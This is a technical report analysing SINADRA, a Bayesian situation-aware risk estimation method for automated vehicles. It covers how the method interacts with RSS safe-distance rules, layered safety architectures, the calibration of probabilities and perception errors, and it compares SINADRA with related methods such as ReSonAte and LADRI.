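RSS no longer guarantees safety once another driver exceeds the bounds it assumes. Suppose the ego vehicle lowers b_max from 8 to 6 m/s² on the motorway and follows at 84 metres. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², this gap may be almost 19 metres too short. Braking at 4 m/s², the ego vehicle would hit the stationary car at about 44 km/h. If it had kept the worst-case value, it would have stopped in time, so the mistaken estimate removed the guarantee.

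Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues already allow RSS parameters to change during a drive, with different values for wet, icy or snowy roads. But ice physically limits how hard the car in front can brake, whereas an empty pavement only makes hard braking less likely. The driver may still brake hard for a cat or a dashboard warning light.

Even a correct estimate can cause difficulty if it changes suddenly, because the proof assumes that the ego vehicle begins its response when the gap has just become unsafe. If the camera software reports the woman while the ego vehicle is following at 20 metres, the required gap jumps to 26 metres and the ego vehicle is immediately six metres short. It can recover by slowing to about 45 km/h, where 20 metres are enough. With a second to respond and braking at 4 m/s², it reaches that speed about 1.35 seconds after the report, which is soon enough if the driver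 in front brakes two seconds after the report. If that driver brakes at 8 m/s² just as the report arrives, the ego vehicle hits the car in front at about 25 km/h.

Schneider and colleagues propose keeping a simple, conventionally engineered last layer of defence beneath the others. The risk estimate may then come from software with lower safety integrity, because the last layer is responsible for safety. Ideally, the outer layers work so well that the last one rarely has to act. The LOPAAS project is named after such layers of protection.

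How much the last layer helps depends on the braking it assumes. If it assumes that the car in front may brake at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle at only 4, it requires the full 103 metres, and SINADRA cannot shorten the gap. It can allow a shorter gap only by assuming that the ego vehicle brakes harder. If the ego vehicle can brake at 8 m/s² in an emergency, the same formula requires just under 39 metres. The vehicle could then follow at 84 metres, well above that minimum, and a wrong estimate would lead to an emergency stop instead of a crash.

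Such a layer still assumes the worst about the car in front, and it also assumes that the ego vehicle can brake hard. If worn tyres or a heavy load reduced the ego vehicle's emergency braking to 5 m/s², the last layer would need 77 metres and most of the saving would disappear. The vehicle behind must also be able to stop in time, and on a bus, braking at 8 m/s² would throw standing passengers to the floor.

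Both layers may share a weakness in perception. In Schneider and colleagues' architecture, the driving function and the risk management use the same perception software. If it misjudges the distance to the car in front, the risk estimate and the RSS check can both be wrong. *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (2024) calls the integration of situation-aware risk management into ordinary driving software an open challenge, partly for this reason. Giving the last layer its own sensor, such as a radar that measures only the distance and closing speed of whatever is ahead, would remove much of the problem but add cost.

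With a strong last layer, SINADRA would give passengers a smoother ride, which is not the benefit its designers usually stress. A vehicle that can brake at 8 m/s² could always follow at 46.5 metres without a risk estimate and leave the rare cases to the last layer, but it would make more emergency stops. SINADRA would reduce these stops by letting the vehicle keep the short gap where hard braking is unlikely and drop back where it is likely. This improvement is useful and much easier to justify than a shorter gap whose safety depends on the estimate.

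A more cautious design would let SINADRA tighten the bounds but not loosen them. Regulators would agree on a moderate b_max, say 6 m/s², and the vehicle would raise it to 8 when it detected a reason for hard braking. If the software missed a pedestrian, the vehicle would still have the guarantee that the regulators had accepted. The objection would not disappear, because regulators would still have to decide that 6 is acceptable when the software detects nothing, but they, rather than the software, would make that decision.

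### Related experiments and Intel's own projects

No published experiment appears to combine SINADRA with RSS. The closest SINADRA work is the 2023 motion controller that used its behaviour probabilities. Such an experiment should be practical, since Intel's RSS library and SINADRA's program both work with Python and the CARLA simulator. Researchers could measure how much the average gap shrinks and how often the car in front exceeds the adjusted bound.

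Others have already replaced fixed RSS parameters with estimates. *SafeCast* (2025) infers road users' acceleration and braking limits from their past movements and uses these limits to help a neural network forecast where vehicles will go. But it does not use them to set any vehicle's safe distance, and it infers them from observed motion rather than from the visible causes that SINADRA uses.

Intel has pursued similar aims separately from SINADRA. Buerkle and Oboril's October 2021 patent application, *Proactive Vehicle Safety System*, describes calculating a safe range of speeds and accelerations for a stretch of road. The ego vehicle would adapt to the road in advance instead of waiting for a gap to become unsafe. In the application's summary, the calculation uses information about the road segment, whereas SINADRA predicts what a particular road user will do.

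The SafeADArchitect project, which Intel joined, had a broader scope. In its announcement, Intel gave a reason much like IESE's, that automated vehicles often give up usability for safety. In cities, hidden areas and unpredictable road users often force a human to step in. The partners planned to spend two and a half years developing ways to monitor and reduce risks in real time, including collisions and loss of vehicle control. They also wanted safety layers for the whole system, from sensors and computer hardware to the driving platform, and an easier route to certification under the functional safety standard ISO 26262. The announcement does not mention SINADRA or Bayesian networks.

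## What the tests show and whether the estimate can be trusted

After Reich and colleagues demonstrated SINADRA in CARLA, researchers applied it to a car's motion controller, a warehouse and a team of search-and-rescue drones. Most of the results concern speed and efficiency. Those gains can be trusted only if the underlying probabilities are right, and the tests provide much less evidence about that.

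### The controller, the warehouse and the drones

Suppose the motion controller in *Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* must keep a minimum gap, with at most a 0.1% probability of violating it, and the network estimates a 1% probability of hard braking. The controller may then choose a gap that would be too short in one out of ten cases of hard braking, because 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If a pedestrian near the kerb raises the probability of hard braking to 14.3%, the gap may be too short in only about seven out of a thousand such cases.

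According to the paper, this made driving less conservative without adding safety violations. The manufacturer can set how often the emergency braking assistant is likely to step in, and the owner might be able to adjust this through a safe interface. An owner could then accept more emergency stops to get shorter gaps. But the limit holds only if the network's probabilities are right. If the network predicts that drivers will brake hard on 1% of approaches and they actually do so on 5%, the same plan violates the constraint on 0.5% of approaches, five times the limit.

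*Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency* (Reich, Gerber and colleagues, 2022) addresses warehouse robots that stop too often. It describes two existing ways to protect workers. Either the warehouse keeps people and robots apart, or a robot stops whenever its planned path crosses a danger area around a worker, which engineers have sized for the worst case. The team, from IESE and Hitachi, replaced this fixed assumption with models that assess the risk and the robot's capabilities during operation. Fraunhofer IESE reports a predicted 20% reduction in movement time where people and robots move in similar directions.

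This is a favourable case, since a robot travelling alongside a worker may keep stopping even though the two would never have met. If such situations make up a quarter of a robot's movement time and the rest is unchanged, the overall saving is 5%. Fraunhofer IESE gives no figure for collisions or near misses, so the result supports the efficiency claim but not the safety claim.

Rasmus Adler told Fraunhofer in 2023 that the approach worked "very well" in simple environments such as warehouses, and that Hitachi planned to equip its driverless forklifts with it. It is unclear whether Hitachi has done so. According to Fraunhofer IESE's account of the project, Hitachi adopted the engineering method in one development project, with others to follow, but the account mentions no forklifts in service.

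In the drone study by Nikolaou and colleagues, three drones searched an area for people, and SINADRA estimated how serious it would be to have missed someone. Two other tools monitored the neural network that detects people. SafeML measures how much the current camera images differ from the training images, and DeepKnowledge examines the network's internal activity. At a higher altitude, the uncertainty from the three tools exceeded a threshold of 90%, so the drone descended. The uncertainty then fell to about 75%, and accuracy reached 99.8%.

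It is impossible to tell how much of this was due to SINADRA, because Nikolaou and colleagues report only the combined effect and leave SINADRA off the list of integrated tools when describing the experimental set-up. They also give no accuracy for the higher altitude. People look larger from lower down, so a simple rule to fly lower might have worked about as well.

The 75% cannot be a probability of error either, because the detector would then be right only a quarter of the time. Engineers can use such a score to decide when a drone should look again, but not directly in a risk calculation. The study's other main result, 91% availability compared with 80% without the project's tools, did not involve SINADRA. It comes from a test in which one drone's battery failed and a reliability monitor called SafeDrones let it finish its mission instead of returning at once.

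IESE and RRLab planned to test their combined risk models in simulation and on an autonomous shuttle bus. RRLab's project description contains only the plan, so SINADRA has no known result from a real road vehicle.

### Causes missing from the network

The full title of Reich and Trapp's paper includes the word "assurable". A risk estimate is assurable if engineers can give an assessor good reasons to trust it before the vehicle goes into service. Among other things, they need to show that the network includes the causes that matter. Schneider and colleagues write that identifying the relevant risk factors is an unsolved problem, as is finding a criterion that combines them into a boundary between safe and unsafe situations.

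The problem is worse for off-road machines. Fraunhofer IESE's *Pioneering Situation-aware Autonomy and Safety for Off-Highway Machinery in Unpredictable Terrain*, which recommends SINADRA for such machines, warns that describing even simple terrain takes a vast set of rules. It suggests dividing the surroundings into six layers: the ground, infrastructure, temporary changes, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information. This makes engineers less likely to forget a whole category, such as lighting, but they may still miss a particular cause, such as a school around the corner from a crossing.

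The network's estimate can be correct on average even if the network omits a cause of hard braking. Suppose drivers brake hard on 5.5% of approaches to an empty-looking crossing when the school day ends and on 0.5% at other times, and that one approach in ten falls in the end-of-school period. The average is 1%. If the network has no variable for the school, a check across all approaches will confirm its estimate of 1%, but when children are leaving school that estimate will be less than a fifth of the true rate.

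### Wrong probabilities

Engineers may include every important cause and still get the probabilities wrong. A network is calibrated if events it gives a 1% probability happen about 1% of the time. Suppose engineers fill in the crossing network's tables from recordings in a quiet town, where drivers brake hard on 1% of approaches when nobody is near the crossing. If the manufacturer then sells the vehicle in a city where the figure is 3%, the network will underestimate how often drivers there brake hard.

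When the camera software reports nobody, the network estimates the probability of hard braking at 0.013, but the true probability is 0.033. Under the one-in-a-thousand rule from the previous section, the ego vehicle assumes that the car in front will brake at no more than 5.4 m/s² and follows at 20 metres. It calculates a 0.0007 chance of harder braking, but the real chance is about 0.0017. It should have assumed 6 m/s² and kept 22 metres. With 100 such crossings a day, the car in front exceeds the assumed braking about once every six days instead of once every two weeks.

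The vehicle cannot detect this from its own calculation, because the arithmetic is correct but the input is wrong. Engineers can detect it by counting cases of hard braking. In 1,000 approaches where the camera software reports nobody, they would expect 13 cases and find about 33. This gives SINADRA an advantage over a method that produces only a collision risk, because engineers can check its behaviour predictions without waiting for crashes. Predictions of extreme braking take longer to check, because the network predicts braking above 5.4 m/s² only about once in 1,500 approaches.

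No such check of SINADRA's probabilities appears to have been published. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) reports a comparable check of a different method, also called ReSonAte, which was developed at Vanderbilt University. The method uses bow-tie diagrams, which trace how a threat such as a crossing pedestrian can lead to a collision and which barriers might prevent it. The software multiplies the rate of each threat by the probability that all the barriers fail, which changes with the conditions. In heavy rain, for example, the radar behind the emergency brake becomes less reliable.

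The researchers estimated these probabilities from simulated drives. They then ran an automated car through 46 scenes in CARLA, with varied weather and camera faults, and compared the estimated collision rates with the collisions in 608 runs. A few of these scenes had also been used to estimate the probabilities, so the test was not entirely independent. Estimated and observed rates were strongly correlated, but the estimates were too high above one collision per minute. ReSonAte showed a clear but modest improvement over a fixed rate of 0.829 collisions per minute, the average over all the runs, which nobody could have known beforehand. Its log-likelihood, a measure of how well the estimates fit the outcomes, was 30.9 higher, which means that it gave what actually happened about 5% more probability per run.

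The test also had plenty of crash data because the car crashed almost once a minute. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that crashes in a finished product often result from rare combinations of conditions and faults, which random sampling would seldom produce. Their test concerned the car's own ability to avoid obstacles, such as when a camera is blurred, whereas SINADRA predicts what other road users will do. The test shows how to check a risk estimate, but it is not a substitute for testing SINADRA itself.

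### Perception errors and unfamiliar situations

A Bayesian network can allow for perception errors if engineers have measured how often those errors occur. The crossing network already includes a 16% chance that the camera software misses a pedestrian. Errors that share a cause are harder to allow for. If three successive camera images without a pedestrian are treated as independent evidence, the probability that someone is there falls from 0.1 to about 0.0005. But if a parked van blocks the view, all three images are empty for the same reason, and the probability should stay at 0.1.

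This matters for one remedy that Schneider and colleagues discuss, which is software that estimates how likely a neural network's output is to be wrong in the current conditions. The estimate is often so high that the vehicle would react too frequently, so researchers have combined estimates from successive moments. This can filter out brief errors, but it must not count the same obstructed view as new evidence each time. Fog may both lower the vehicle's assessment of its own capabilities and raise its estimate of the risk. Schneider and colleagues say that engineers need to separate the two assessments carefully. Otherwise, the vehicle could slow down twice for the same fog.

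Unfamiliar situations are harder to handle because a Bayesian network can produce a probability even for a scene its designers never considered. If the camera software fails to recognise someone in a large carnival costume as a person, the network receives "no pedestrian" and, with no variable that would reveal the mistake, calculates a low risk.

The off-highway white paper from Fraunhofer IESE proposes using surprise as a warning. The machine predicts what it should perceive next, and a wrong prediction, such as when a person suddenly disappears from view, suggests that its assumptions about the surroundings no longer hold. If the surprise is large and lasting, the machine should move to a safe state. At the crossing, though, this method can detect unexpected hard braking only once it has begun. Comparing camera images with the training images, as SafeML does, could give an earlier warning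 because it does not depend on a failed prediction. The white paper also notes that stopping is not always safe, for example when a robot is climbing a hill or working in a disaster area.

### Learning the risk or writing rules for it

LADRI (Learning-based Dynamic Risk Indicator) uses machine learning to rate risk from sensor data. In *LADRI*, Patel and Liggesmeyer (2024) tested it in two simulated situations. In one, the ego vehicle accelerated unintentionally behind a car travelling at 60 km/h, and in the other it braked for no reason with a car behind it. They report that LADRI captured the changes in risk accurately, but acknowledge that its neural networks produce predictions without explanations.

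Patel's (2024) dissertation, *Learning-based Dynamic Risk Indicators (LADRI) for Risk Prediction in Automated Driving Systems*, compared how well four types of model predicted classes of severity and controllability in simulated motorway driving. Gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees that correct one another's errors, reached 99.9% accuracy on both. A neural network reached 91% on severity and 87% on controllability. Patel then tested the models with a heavier car, a slippery road and other vehicles cutting in.

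These scores are much higher than anything available for SINADRA, but they measure something different. LADRI's training involves predefined classification rules, so near-perfect accuracy may largely mean that a model has learned those rules. High accuracy does not show that the classes match the injuries real crashes would cause.

Patel's dissertation is also one of the few sources that criticize SINADRA directly. Patel describes SINADRA's real-time data processing as limited and doubts that it can capture complex interactions at intersections or predict pedestrians' intentions accurately. Patel recommends testing how sensitive the estimated collision risk is to environmental factors. The doubts about intersections and pedestrians seem fair, since the best-documented examples of SINADRA in road traffic involve lane changes and a car braking ahead.

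Patel's criticism of SINADRA's speed is less convincing because it includes no measurement. ReSonAte's risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, while the software monitoring its sensors and neural network increased the car's processing time from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. A large Bayesian network could take longer than ReSonAte's simple multiplication, but the monitoring may well add more time than the risk calculation. Patel was also developing a competing method, but was hardly an outsider, since Liggesmeyer supervised the dissertation and its acknowledgements thank Reich.

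Haupt's dissertation instead uses written safety rules to infer risk during driving. Its framework, STATUS, extends the usual hazard analysis to include moving objects around the vehicle and stores the results in an ontology, a formal description of types of things and how they relate. Haupt tested STATUS on a motorway driving function in simulated scenarios.

An assessor can read such rules directly, and there may be no probability tables to calibrate. But the engineers still have to think of every important cause, and a simple rule can't give less weight to a doubtful camera report, as a Bayesian network can. Also, if a rule allows a shorter gap when the pavement looks empty, someone has already judged that hard braking is improbable there, without writing down the probability where an assessor could check it.

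### Safety integrity and layers of protection

Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open research question whether safety measures for AI-based risk models can be as effective as those for conventional software. Safety standards grade a function's integrity and specify measures against hardware and software faults for each grade. These measures work well when engineers have already defined what the system should do, but a risk estimate helps define what it should do. Tests can show that a program multiplies 0.7 by 0.20 correctly without showing that 0.20 is the right probability for a particular road.

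Their answer is the conventional last layer of defence from the previous section, an idea the LOPAAS project developed. IESE contributed dynamic risk management, IKS worked on detecting situations with AI and monitoring the uncertainty, and the University of York worked on the safety argument. According to Fraunhofer, the partners had robotaxis and motorway pilots in mind and studied their safety concepts using motorway pilot scenarios.

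Driving Vision News' *Lopaas* (July 2024) reported that the project had developed a safety architecture that should enable a vehicle to assess its options in real time. An architecture assigns responsibilities to components, so it can limit the damage from a poor estimate, but it does not make the estimate more accurate.

But it could make errors easier to find. Suppose a manufacturer designs its vehicles so that the last layer should intervene once in 10,000 crossings. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each passing 100 crossings a day, should record about ten interventions a day. If it records 30, engineers will know within days that something in the estimate is wrong, probably before anyone is hurt. The count would not include pedestrians whom both layers missed, because the last layer would not have intervened.
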